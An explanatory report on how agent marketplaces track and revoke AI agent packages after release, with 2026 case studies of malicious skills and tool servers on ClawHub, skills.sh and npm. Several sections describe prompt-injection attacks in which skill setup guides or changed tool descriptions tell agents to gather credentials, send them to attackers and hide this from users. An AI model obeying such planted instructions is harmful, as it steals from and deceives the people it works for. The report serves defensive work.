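# Monitoring and revoking AI agents after marketplace release

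## What a marketplace releases and what it can still control

An agent marketplace is an online catalogue where people and companies get AI agents, or add-ons that give agents new abilities. It resembles an app store, except that its software uses the user's own access to read mail, move files and call other services. After release, the marketplace needs to know which versions are in use, notice when one misbehaves, stop it and make sure it stays stopped. How much of this the marketplace can do depends mostly on where the software runs and who holds its credentials.

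Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, defines an AI agent as software that can take actions in other systems on a person's behalf, rather than only generate text. He gives a hypothetical but plausible example of a small finance team whose agent sorts invoice emails, extracts the totals and saves the attachments to a shared drive. Someone on the team installs an add-on advertised as matching invoices automatically. It requests wide permissions over the team's mail and documents, and nobody objects because the job seems to need them. A week later, a supplier calls because the automation has forwarded a confidential internal attachment. Nobody can tell which add-on ran, whether it changed after installation, or whether disabling it stops it.

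An agent package is anything a marketplace distributes that lets an agent act, whether a whole agent or an extension to one. The publisher is the person or company that submitted the package, and the operator is the organisation that runs the marketplace. The host runtime is the program, on a laptop or a server, that loads the package and carries out its actions. Some operators also make the host runtime. OpenAI, for example, runs both a plugin directory and ChatGPT, the application that uses the plugins. Other operators run only a catalogue and have far fewer ways to respond when something goes wrong.

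Packages include skills, tool servers and plugins. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and several dozen products have since adopted it. A tool server is a program that offers an agent a set of operations, such as "search invoices", usually through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A plugin bundles skills, tool servers or both.

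### Three ways of distributing an agent

The operator has the most control when it runs the package on its own servers, as Microsoft does for agents that customers build inside its 365 Copilot service. A customer's administrator can block such an agent, which stops everyone in the organisation from using it until the administrator unblocks it. The administrator can also delete the agent. Microsoft warns that deletion can take up to 24 hours to reach every user, though people who still see the agent listed cannot interact with it. The scope of a block depends on where the agent was built. Blocking an agent built in Copilot's own tools removes it from Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft applications, but blocking one built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat.

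Many packages run on the publisher's servers instead, and the user's agent calls them over the internet. The marketplace then distributes little more than an address and a description. Anthropic's Connectors Directory lists tool servers of this kind. Anthropic tells users that the developer controls which tools a connector exposes and can change them at any time, including after Anthropic has reviewed them. Anyone who has a server's address can also add it to Claude as a custom connector, even if the directory doesn't list it.

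An operator that makes the host runtime still has strong control over these remote packages, because every call from its own application passes through it. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), the company can immediately disable an app it suspects of being malicious, remove it from directories and block future calls to it. OpenAI does not control what the developer's server stores. Its controls also do not cover every route. For example, the settings that govern custom tool servers in ChatGPT do not directly govern the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the finance team also connected the same invoice server to another company's agent, disabling the app at OpenAI would not affect that connection.

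The operator has the least control when the user copies the package to a device. Skills are usually distributed this way. So are Claude's desktop extensions, which run on the user's computer with the user's permissions, and Codex plugins, which the program installs into a local cache. A business can also copy a package to rented machines. According to AWS's *AI agent products*, buyers can either call a vendor's hosted agent or run the agent as a container (a self-contained software bundle) in their own cloud environment. The host runtime determines what a copied package can access. Li and colleagues point out that an identical skill file runs inside a sandbox, a walled-off environment, on Anthropic's programming interface, yet can run with full local privileges under Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code has since added isolation modes. They also describe a trust model in which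 a single approval at installation persists, so the user may never be prompted to reconsider.

The table shows what the operator can reach in each arrangement, assuming the operator has no special agreement with the user's employer or the outside services involved.

| | Hosted by the marketplace | Hosted by the publisher, called remotely | Copied to the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Yes | Yes, but users may connect without one | Yes, but copies may circulate elsewhere |
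| Files | Yes | No; the code sits on the publisher's server | Only the marketplace's own copy |
| Running process | Yes | No; the operator can only block calls that pass through its own runtime | Only if the host runtime checks for the operator's orders and obeys them |
| Credentials | Those the operator stores | Those the operator stores, not those the publisher holds | Usually none; they sit on the device |
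| Model | Yes, where the operator supplies it | The model of the calling agent, if the operator runs that agent; not a model on the publisher's server | No, unless the runtime depends on a model the operator serves |
| Outside services | Only the operator's own calls to them | Only calls that pass through the operator | No |

The problem in the bottom row is the same in every column. Once the invoice add-on has forwarded an attachment, the message is in somebody else's mail system and no marketplace can recall it. The model row matters because much of the control that large AI companies have comes from serving the model themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats consumer hardware and independently run open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) as conditions under which platform-dependent controls weaken. An agent that runs on a downloaded model can keep running without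 anything further from its marketplace.

An employer may have control over installed agents that the marketplace operator lacks. Microsoft sells companies a tool that lists the devices running OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and lets administrators apply device policies to them. The employer has this control because it manages the laptops. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw packages, does not gain it by supplying a skill, and home users have no such administrator.

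A single package can also combine copied files with hosted tools. The invoice add-on might contain a skill, copied to each laptop, that tells the agent how to match invoices to orders, along with the address of a tool server that the publisher runs. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a publisher must upload a new file to change the skill, but changes its hosted tools on its own server, which OpenAI scans daily. An operator therefore has to work out what it can still control for each component. In this example, switching off the server would leave the skill's instructions on every laptop.

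### Tokens, hashes and signatures

Stopping an agent often means cutting off its access, which usually depends on tokens. When the finance team connects the add-on to its mailbox, the mail service asks a team member to approve the connection and then issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request in place of a password. The token has limits called scopes, which might let the agent read mail but not send it. Most access tokens expire within minutes or hours, so the service may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that the holder can exchange for new access tokens without the user having to approve the connection again. Cancelling only the access token achieves little, because the agent can use the refresh token to get another.

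OpenAI keeps refresh tokens encrypted on its own servers. When an app makes a call, the platform uses the refresh token to obtain a short-lived access token, holds it in memory during the call and discards it almost immediately afterwards. The platform never passes either token to the model, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract them by manipulating the model. The stored tokens are typically revoked and deleted when a user or administrator switches the app off, among other triggers. This works well as long as OpenAI has the only copy of the tokens.

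Many delegated tokens are bearer credentials, which means that anyone who holds one can use it. A mail service, for example, cannot distinguish the approved agent from anyone else who presents the same token. If a package on a laptop has read the token and sent it elsewhere, only the mail service can refuse it. Static API keys, an older type of credential that works as a fixed password for a program, are worse because they commonly last until somebody cancels them by hand. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of credential and rates the revocability of static API keys as "manual, irregular". It finds that the revocability of delegated tokens varies with the deployment, and that the identities cloud systems issue to running programs are short-lived and easy to replace.

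People can use hashes and signatures to check whether a file is the one the marketplace approved. A file hash is a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change, even of one character, gives a different one. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the SHA-256 hash of a malicious ClawHub skill that posed as a trading assistant. Defenders can use this hash to find the same file under another name, but an attacker can avoid a match by changing a single byte.

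A publisher digitally signs a file with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those contents. A valid signature does not show that the package is safe, because a malicious publisher can sign its packages too. A host runtime can also use signatures to check that an order to stop a package came from the operator.

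An operator can keep a release record for each package it approves, listing the publisher, version, file hashes, permissions and declared model. This record can be exact for a copied package but not for a remote server, because the operator never holds the server's code and so cannot hash it. The operator can record the server's address and tool descriptions, but the publisher can change what the tools do without changing their descriptions.

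### Delisting, suspension and revocation

Delisting removes a package from search and prevents new installations, but it does not affect copies that users already have. Routine administrative changes can also leave existing connections in place. When a publisher moves its server and updates its entry in Claude's directory, existing connections keep working at the old address and users stay signed in. When a company restricts which ChatGPT workspaces may connect to its accounts, the restriction does not automatically end existing connections. Both controls work as designed, because they apply only when a connection is made.

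Suspension is a reversible order that stops a package from running or using its access. Revocation permanently withdraws the package's permission to run and the access that users or services granted it. Standards for digital credentials already make this distinction. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), a web standard for publishing whether a credential is still valid, specifies that suspension temporarily and reversibly prevents a credential's acceptance, while revocation irreversibly cancels its validity. *Token Status List (TSL)* (IETF, 2026), a draft from the internet standards body, describes a way to tell services whether an issuer has invalidated or suspended a token.

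Marketplaces use words like "revoked" loosely, so readers of their policies should check what each term affects. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lists "revoked" alongside "hidden" and "quarantined" as a reason a listing may be unavailable on public install surfaces. This describes delisting, which doesn't guarantee that a copy already installed on someone's laptop has stopped running.

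Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity, which also work well for describing a package's status over time. A registered package has a record with an owner and a set of permissions but is not yet in use. An active package may run. A suspended package may not run but can return to active. A retired package has permanently lost its permission to run, but its record remains. They distinguish retirement from deletion because without the record, nobody could later prove what the agent was or who was responsible for it.

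Retiring a version instead of deleting its entry also has practical benefits. Suppose a laptop reconnects after a month offline and checks the status of version 1.4 of the invoice add-on. A retired entry tells the laptop's software not to run that version, whereas a deleted entry returns only an unknown status, and many programs will run a version whose status is unknown. Keeping the record also lets the operator recognise the same files if somebody uploads them under a new name.

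Existing systems handle deletion differently. The public registry of MCP tool servers generally keeps its entries unchanged except for a status field. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* explains that even "deleted" is a status that other catalogues can read and copy. Microsoft's delete command for Copilot agents permanently removes the agent from the inventory, along with all its associated files. An administrator who uses it during an incident may destroy material that an investigator needs, but can avoid this by blocking the agent first.

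### Four questions for a marketplace's records

Bouzoukas, who works on platform governance, offers a test for all of this alongside a set of proposed duties for marketplaces. He argues that a marketplace is not ready to distribute extensions at scale unless it can answer four questions from its own records:

- What ran?
- What access did it have at the time?
- What did it change?
- When was it stopped?

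The requirement to answer "from its own records" makes the test demanding, and how demanding depends on who hosts the package. An operator that hosts the package can log all four answers itself, at least until an action enters an outside service. With a remote package, the operator can log the traffic. OpenAI gives business customers a record of each app call that includes the time, user, request and response, and keeps the files for 30 days. For the invoice add-on, this record would show that the agent sent an attachment to the publisher's server, but not where the server sent it next.

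A marketplace that runs only a catalogue may know nothing about a copied package except that somebody downloaded version 1.4 on a certain day. The remaining answers may be on the laptop or in the mail service's logs, or may never have been recorded. To pass the test, such a marketplace would need host runtimes that report back to it, and users would have to accept that their agents send records of their activity to an outside party. The last of the four questions is the hardest for it to answer, because its records show when the operator ordered a stop but not when the package actually stopped on somebody else's machine.

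## What delisting left behind at ClawHub and skills.sh in 2026

In 2026, ClawHub and skills.sh removed malicious skills from their listings, but the copies users had already installed stayed on their machines. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, received hundreds of malicious uploads within about a week. At skills.sh, a directory run by the cloud company Vercel, an attacker listed harmless skills and made them malicious six days later. Vercel took them down within 12 hours of a report. Even deleting every installed copy would not have undone all the harm, because some skills had also created scheduled jobs or stolen credentials.

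### ClawHub, January to May

The first malicious skills appeared on ClawHub on 27 January. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counted 386 of them by early February, from only seven accounts, one of which had published 354. At about the same time, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. An OpenClaw bot took part in the audit, and researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi judged 341 skills malicious, about 12% of the catalogue, and attributed 335 of these to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

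The ClawHavoc skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters. Their documentation looked professional, but it included a "prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. On Macs this was usually Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent by the month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the malware was separate from the skill, deleting the skill from ClawHub, or even from the user's laptop, would not have removed it.

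ClawHub began removing skills within days, but attackers could easily republish them. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that posed as ClawHub's command-line tool. It had 7,743 downloads when Snyk found it on 2 February, and ClawHub removed it on 3 February. Later that day, Snyk found a renamed version on the marketplace, which soon had nearly 100 installations.

OpenClaw's developers also kept a public archive of the marketplace on GitHub. According to the repository catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the archive held all versions of all skills, and other users had made 294 forks (separate copies) of it by 14 February. ClawHub had deleted at least three of the malicious accounts by early February, including the largest, but OpenSourceMalware found most of their skills still in the archive. In a later post, OpenSourceMalware reported that it had raised the problem several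 times and that the archive was still serving malicious skills. Removing the skills from the archive would not have removed them from forks that already contained them.

*OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by 9 February ClawHub had started screening skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. OpenClaw explained that ClawHub hashes each new skill and looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploads the files, and a language model assesses what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, so it can block a skill it approved the day before, but the announcement doesn't describe a way to notify people who have already downloaded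 it.

OpenClaw acknowledged that the scanning would miss some attacks, particularly malicious instructions in ordinary language. Koi kept searching as the marketplace grew, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills found had more than doubled in about two weeks, although their share of the marketplace had fallen to under 8%.

Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked:

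- Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and led users to password-stealing malware. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, but ClawHub's automated audit passed one and returned no verdict on the other.
- One hid its malicious instructions in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.
- One gave financial advice and steered every recommendation through the publisher's affiliate links.
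- One had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, so that the publisher could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else.

OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. JFrog, another security company, had disclosed the padded skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later. The server behind much of the early malware was still active more than three months after its first disclosure. A laptop that still had one of the February skills could therefore have fetched malware from that server in May.

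Unit 42 found five malicious skills that got through, but the true number may have been much higher. *After the Party* (2026) compared ClawHub's three security scanners on the 61,990 skills that all three had covered and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. After people adjudicated the results, the study estimated that the best scanner caught about 61% of problem skills and the worst about 22%.

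Unit 42 reports that some of the early skills, disguised as automatic updaters, also registered cron jobs, which are commands that the operating system runs on a schedule. Because these jobs run whether or not the skill's folder still exists, they kept the machine in contact with the attackers' server after the user had removed the skill. Somebody has to find and remove them separately.

### What "revoked" means in ClawHub's rules and software

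ClawHub's moderation rules apply "revoked" to listings, and they changed little during 2026. OpenClaw's May documentation, June moderation page and November version all tell readers not to install a revoked release unless its owner fixes the problem or moderators restore it. This advice does not help anyone who has already installed the release, and it means a revoked listing can return.

The rules also mention "token revocation" as a penalty for serious abuse. Publishers use these tokens to access ClawHub's API. Revoking them can stop a banned publisher from uploading more skills, but it doesn't affect an installed skill's access to a user's mailbox or files.

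The OpenClaw software does slightly more than the moderation rules suggest. According to *Skills CLI*, the documentation for OpenClaw's command-line tool as of October 2026, the software checks a community skill's status before installing or updating it, and refuses a release that ClawHub has marked malicious or blocked. This prevents a machine from receiving a bad version but doesn't remove a copy that is already installed.

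The software also has a verify command that looks up the installed version of a skill and returns ClawHub's stored verdict. This is the closest thing to a revocation check in the documented commands, but somebody has to run it, and it reports a failure without disabling or deleting the skill. A company could run the command every hour on all its machines and write its own program to remove any skill that fails, which would give it a basic form of revocation that ClawHub does not provide.

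Users have to remove a bad skill themselves with a separate ClawHub tool, which asks for confirmation before deleting the folder. By default, the agent detects the change on its next turn, but if the user has turned off change monitoring, the skill can stay loaded until a new session starts. OpenClaw also lets users import skills into a personal library and attach them to particular sessions. Removing a skill from that library does not detach versions already selected for existing sessions.

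Some installations have even less protection. Users can install a skill directly from a GitHub repository, such as a fork of the archive, and the update command skips these copies. Official publishers bypass the status check. ClawHub also lets OpenClaw users install skills listed on skills.sh, and labels them "Not scanned by ClawHub".

OpenClaw has other ways of warning people, but they all depend on the user paying attention. The strongest label in OpenClaw's *Security Audits* is "Malicious", which comes with the advice "Do not install". For security failures in ClawHub itself, OpenClaw promises to tell the public when users need to act, for example by replacing their credentials. Koi released a scanner that checks installed skills against its own list of malicious ones, but people have to know about it and install it. They also have to avoid the fake security scanners that Koi found among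 the malicious skills.

As of late 2026, then, OpenClaw's documentation describes no order that ClawHub can send to stop an installed skill.

### The Paperclip look-alikes on skills.sh

Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes skills.sh as "a leaderboard, not a registry". Anyone can publish a skill in their own GitHub repository, and it appears on the site once people install it with Vercel's command-line tool. *Context Matters* (2026) found that ClawHub distributes skill files itself, whereas Vercel's tool downloads them directly from GitHub. Vercel can therefore remove a listing, but only GitHub or the publisher can remove the files behind it.

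In July 2026 an attacker used skills.sh to distribute look-alikes of the skills that come with Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The security company Zenity discovered the campaign, and Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it from GitHub's records and archived copies of the site.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker sets up a look-alike GitHub organisation and copies Paperclip's source code into it |
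| 5 July | skills.sh first shows installs for the skills, which are still identical to the genuine ones |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker makes the skills themselves malicious; they reach number 8 on the site's trending list |
| 13 July | The attacker publishes a related package on PyPI, the public index of Python software; researchers catch it in under two hours |
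| 20 July | The attacker publishes a second PyPI package; researchers catch it within the hour |
| 30 July | The attacker adds a further way to trigger the malware, during installation of the fake Paperclip |
| 1 August | Zenity notices the skills late in the day |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The main skill files described genuine tasks. They sent the agent to a separate setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. The attacker put the malicious instructions in that guide. An agent that followed them ran a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent what it found to the attacker. The guide also told the agent to install the attacker's copy of Paperclip instead of the real one.

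In February, Vercel had described a safeguard against this kind of switch. An AI model reviews each skill when people first install it and again when its files change, and the site hides suspicious skills from its rankings. Zenity does not explain why the Paperclip skills were trending throughout July despite this safeguard.

### Why 1.7 million installs is not 1.7 million victims

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs across the malicious family. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, warns that installs are not the same as unique users and that nobody knows how many victims there were.

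The counter records installations rather than people. According to skills.sh's *Privacy*, Vercel's tool reports each installation with a short fingerprint based partly on the user's internet address. The site uses the fingerprint to remove duplicates every hour and then discards it, so someone who installs the same skill on Monday and Tuesday can count twice.

The total also combines the install counts of six skills that people probably installed together. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs on the trending list and all six showed 46,600, an average of about 7,770. The six counts must therefore have been almost equal, as expected if most people installed the whole set at once. The tool's documentation, hosted on Mintlify, shows that a single install event can cover several skills. By August, individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, and six times that is close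 to the published total, so the number of separate installations may have been closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million.

Some of those installations may have been automated. Vercel noticed people trying to inflate their install counts within days of launching the site, and it has said that it is suspicious when a new skill from an unknown source reaches the top ten. The Paperclip look-alikes fit that description, although Zenity does not report that the attacker faked any installs. Other installations took place between 5 and 11 July, when the skill files were clean. The setup guide in a malicious copy had no effect until an agent had reason to open it.

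The counter also misses some installations. Users can switch off reporting, and the tool switches it off on servers that companies use to build and test software. Those servers often hold valuable credentials, so they were likely among the attacker's targets. The figure is good evidence that the skills were prominent on the site, but it can't be used to estimate how many people lost credentials.

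### How much of the exposure came from the takedown

The skills were malicious and publicly listed for 22 days, from 11 July to 2 August. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone reported them. Vercel and GitHub acted within 12 hours of Zenity's report, so immediate removal would have shortened the exposure by at most about 2%.

The attacker's PyPI packages were noticed much sooner. Amazon's automated scanner and an independent researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, reported the first package in under two hours, and Mańkowski reported the second within an hour. The packages were probably easier to detect because they contained the password-stealing code, whereas the skills contained instructions to fetch it. PyPI still recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, 13 days after researchers caught the first.

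The PyPI reports could also have exposed the skills. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, published its entry for the first package, *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), on the evening of 13 July. The entry listed the domain where the package sent stolen credentials, and the malicious setup guide had used the same domain since 11 July. If Vercel had searched its listed skills for that domain within a day of the entry appearing, it could have cut the exposure from 22 days to under four. OSV added the second package under the same campaign name a week after the first, as a copy of the entry in Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026) shows, and the skills stayed up for another 13 days.

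All these figures measure how long new users could find the skills on skills.sh, not how long the skills remained dangerous on machines that already had them.

### Why the copies received no revocation

Zenity warned that copied instructions might remain on users' machines, in other repositories and on sites that collect skills. An agent can read an installed skill without contacting skills.sh. Vercel could not warn the affected users individually. According to skills.sh's *CLI Reference*, the installation tool collects no personal or device information, and the site discards even its temporary fingerprints. This protects users' privacy but leaves Vercel without a list of the machines that hold a malicious skill. Anyone who installed one has to remove it by hand, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out.

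Removing the skill may leave other malware behind, because an agent that followed the setup guide may also have installed the attacker's version of Paperclip, which contains its own malicious code and sits outside the skill's folder. The credential-stealing program deleted itself after it ran, so its absence does not show that a machine is safe. Zenity advises companies to search their network records for contact with the attacker's servers, and to treat a machine as compromised if any of the malware ran. Stolen credentials also keep working until someone cancels them. According to the OSV entry, the attacker quickly tested the ones that the first PyPI package had stolen.

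Vercel does not control copies in other repositories. A similar problem affects modules for the Go programming language, which developers usually download through a public cache. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) identified malicious repositories that had disappeared from GitHub by June, tried to download their modules a month later, and found that the cache was still serving many of them. Skills have no single equivalent of that cache, so a defender would have to find and report each fork and collection separately.

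A listing can also outlast the repository it points to. *Context Matters* found 121 skills on skills.sh and another directory that depended on seven GitHub repositories whose owners' account names had become available. An attacker could have registered one of those names, created a repository at the old address and supplied new files to anyone who installed the affected skills. The researchers registered the names to prevent this. A marketplace that asks GitHub to remove a malicious repository therefore also needs to remove every listing that points to its address.

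## Controlling new versions and content fetched after approval

An operator approves an agent package once, but people may run it for months. During that time, the publisher can issue new versions, other developers can change the software the package relies on, and a remote server or web page can start giving the agent different instructions. The Paperclip look-alikes, for example, were harmless when skills.sh first listed them but changed soon afterwards. An operator can detect changes to copied files by comparing them with its release record, but it needs other controls for anything the agent reads from somebody else's server.

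### What the release record contains

A release record needs extra fields when a package relies on outside software or services. The table shows what an operator might enter for version 1.4 of the finance team's invoice add-on.

| Field | Entry for the invoice add-on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Verified company name and public signing key | Detecting impostors and changes of owner |
| Version | 1.4, which replaces 1.3 | Identifying the copy on each device |
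| File hashes | One SHA-256 hash for each file | Detecting changed, missing or extra files |
| Dependencies | Exact version and hash of each software library it needs | Detecting changes in other developers' code |
| Permissions | Read mail; write to one shared folder | Limiting the package and noticing new requests |
| Remote tools | Server address and a hash of the tool definitions | Detecting changed descriptions |
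| Outside pages | Every web address that the instructions tell the agent to open | Deciding what the agent may fetch |
| Declared model | Name and version of the AI model | Checking for silent model substitution |
| Status | Active; oldest version still safe to run is 1.3 | Refusing withdrawn and vulnerable versions |

The permissions entry is only useful if the host runtime enforces it. ChatGPT's original plugins, which OpenAI retired in 2024, could perform only the operations that their manifests declared. Li and colleagues point out, however, that the specification for skills doesn't require a runtime to enforce what a skill declares. Declarations can also be incomplete. When ClawHub reviewed a skill for designing web pages, it found that the instructions expected an API key that the listing didn't declare. An operator therefore has to write the permissions entry from its own reading of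 the instructions, rather than copy what the publisher submitted.

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a working registry on Amazon's cloud that stores each agent's model, tools, version and test results. Each new version gets a separate record with a link to the one it replaces, which preserves the history after an upgrade. The paper's example record could show an operator which version passed its tests, but it has no file hashes, so it could not show whether a particular laptop is running that version.

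### How a host runtime checks a package

A host runtime can compare a package with its release record in five steps:

1. It downloads the record and checks the operator's signature, using a public key that came with the runtime. Otherwise, an attacker who altered the package could alter the record to match.
2. It calculates the hash of every file and compares the results with the record. It also rejects any file the record doesn't list, because an agent might read instructions from it.
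3. It checks the publisher's signature on the package.
4. It confirms that the version is still active.
5. It loads exactly the files it has just checked.

The runtime should repeat these steps every time it loads the package, because another program or the agent itself can edit the files after installation. A match shows only that the files are the ones the operator approved.

The publisher's signature helps when an attacker takes control of where the files are stored. AIR, a security company that sells its own managed marketplace, describes a takeover of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use. Control of a repository does not normally give an attacker the publisher's private key, so the attacker's new files would fail the signature check.

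AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, reports a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI install plugins. Marketplaces for these coding agents can tie a plugin to one reviewed commit, a saved state of its source code identified by a hash. The agents requested that commit but did not check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the repository could make the agent install different code, in one variant by using a branch name that looked like the commit's hash, while the marketplace's record remained correct. According to AIR, marketplaces could block some variants by restricting where publishers keep their code, but only an update to the agent's runtime could fully fix the flaw.

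### Which changes a hash check detects

Even a correct hash check covers only the files that the operator has hashed.

| Change | Does a hash check of the package detect it? | Additional control |
|---|---|---|
| New package version | Yes, but it cannot tell a good version from a bad one | Review of the new version |
| Altered dependency | Only if the record includes the dependency's hash | Exact versions and hashes for all dependencies |
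| Changed tool description on a remote server | No | A separate hash of the tool definitions, checked whenever the runtime receives them |
| Instructions fetched from a web address at run time | No | Instructions bundled with the package, or a block on fetching |

postmark-mcp, a tool server that let agents send email through the Postmark service, turned malicious through an ordinary new version. People installed it from npm, a public index of JavaScript software. Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. The developer had taken the code from Postmark's genuine repository and published it on npm under the same name, so a verified publisher entry might have exposed the package before it turned malicious.

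The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package was removed from npm, which is only about a week's worth at Koi's rate. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept forwarding mail.

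A hash check would have shown that version 1.0.16 differed from 1.0.15, but this is true of every new version. A person or program would still have had to examine the change and notice the added recipient.

An altered dependency is harder to notice because the package's own files may stay the same. Suppose the invoice add-on uses a library for reading PDFs and requires "version 2 or later". A laptop that installs the add-on in March might get version 2.1, and one that installs it in April might get 2.2, with different code from a different developer. If the release record lists version 2.1 and its hash, the runtime can block anything else until the operator has reviewed it.

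### Tool descriptions that change on a remote server

An agent reads a tool's description to decide when and how to use it, so anyone who can edit the description can give the agent instructions. Microsoft illustrates this with a finance team whose agent checks suppliers' bank details through an outside tool server. The server's maintainer changes the description but keeps the tool's name and visible summary. The new description contains an instruction, hidden among formatting advice, to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in the next call. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier and gets a normal answer, while the server sends the invoice data to an attacker.

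The agent has permission for every step, and the server was already on the approved list. Some configurations put a changed description into use without anyone's approval. Microsoft advises companies to review such changes as strictly as changes to an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer writes.

A real campaign used the same method in August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a remote server with two harmless-looking tools, for formatting and summarising text. After a client's third call, the server returned new tool descriptions that directed the agent to look for sensitive data, such as cloud credentials and the SSH keys used to log in to remote machines, and to hide this from the user. The attacker tried to add the server to other people's projects through 23 proposed changes on GitHub. None had been merged through GitHub when the researchers checked,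 so the case is stronger evidence that attackers have tried the technique than that it has caused harm.

Fogel recommends that host runtimes store a fingerprint of the tool definitions at approval and compare it with later versions. The runtime can make the fingerprint by hashing the tools' names, descriptions and inputs in a fixed order. It has to repeat the comparison for every user's connection. An operator that scanned the Deadbugz server every day as a new client, without making three calls, would have seen only the harmless descriptions.

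The fingerprint also cannot reveal changes to the server's own code. The publisher of a remote email tool could add a hidden recipient, as the postmark-mcp developer did in his package, without changing the definitions.

### The AIR test of June 2026

In June 2026, AIR reported a test in which it changed a skill's behaviour without editing the skill. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill, called brand-landingpage, was presented as a way to design a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection of skills that had about 36,000 stars, which are users' endorsements, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill benefited from the collection's reputation. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

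The skill included an instruction for the agent to install Stitch's developer tools by following the documentation at a web address AIR controlled. At first, the address led to the genuine Stitch documentation. The scanners AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones skills.sh uses, rated the skill safe. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), one of the audits on skills.sh, listed external downloads among its findings on 2 May but still rated the skill safe.

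Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. A criminal could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

AIR used the addresses it received to count about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It later wrote that it had "seized control" of "over 26,000 agents", although the script only collected addresses. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed the number and that AIR was launching a product to address the problem.

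Some evidence comes from outside AIR. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows 27,500 installs, which is only weak support for AIR's figure. The site's counter has the same limitations as for the Paperclip skills, and AIR's count would not include anyone who installed the skill but never used it after the page changed. Both figures can be right only if nearly all of those installations ran the script or many agents got the skill by another route.

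Every installed copy would have passed a hash check at any point, because the skill's files never changed. A list of approved web addresses would not have helped either, because the address was harmless when reviewers saw it.

The safest rule is that a package must include all the instructions it needs, so that its file hashes cover them. Publishers would then have to release a new version whenever the documentation changed, which some would find burdensome. The runtime could instead store a hash of the approved page and block the page if it changes, but ordinary documentation changes so often that this would frequently break working packages. Neither rule works unless the runtime also restricts what the agent can fetch and run, because an agent can follow a link that isn't in its instructions.

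### Pinning and renewed approval

A user or company can pin a package so that the runtime keeps using one exact version. The pin should include the file hashes as well as the version number, in case the publisher can replace the files without changing the number. A team that had pinned postmark-mcp to 1.0.15 would not have received the later version with the hidden recipient. Pinning would not have protected anyone from AIR's changed page. It also keeps old faults in place until someone updates the package.

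An operator can let minor updates through and require a new approval when a package asks for more access. The runtime compares the permission lists of the old and new versions and holds the update if the new list adds anything. If version 1.5 of the invoice add-on asked to send mail as well as read it, each user or administrator would have to agree before it ran. The version they had already approved could keep running in the meantime.

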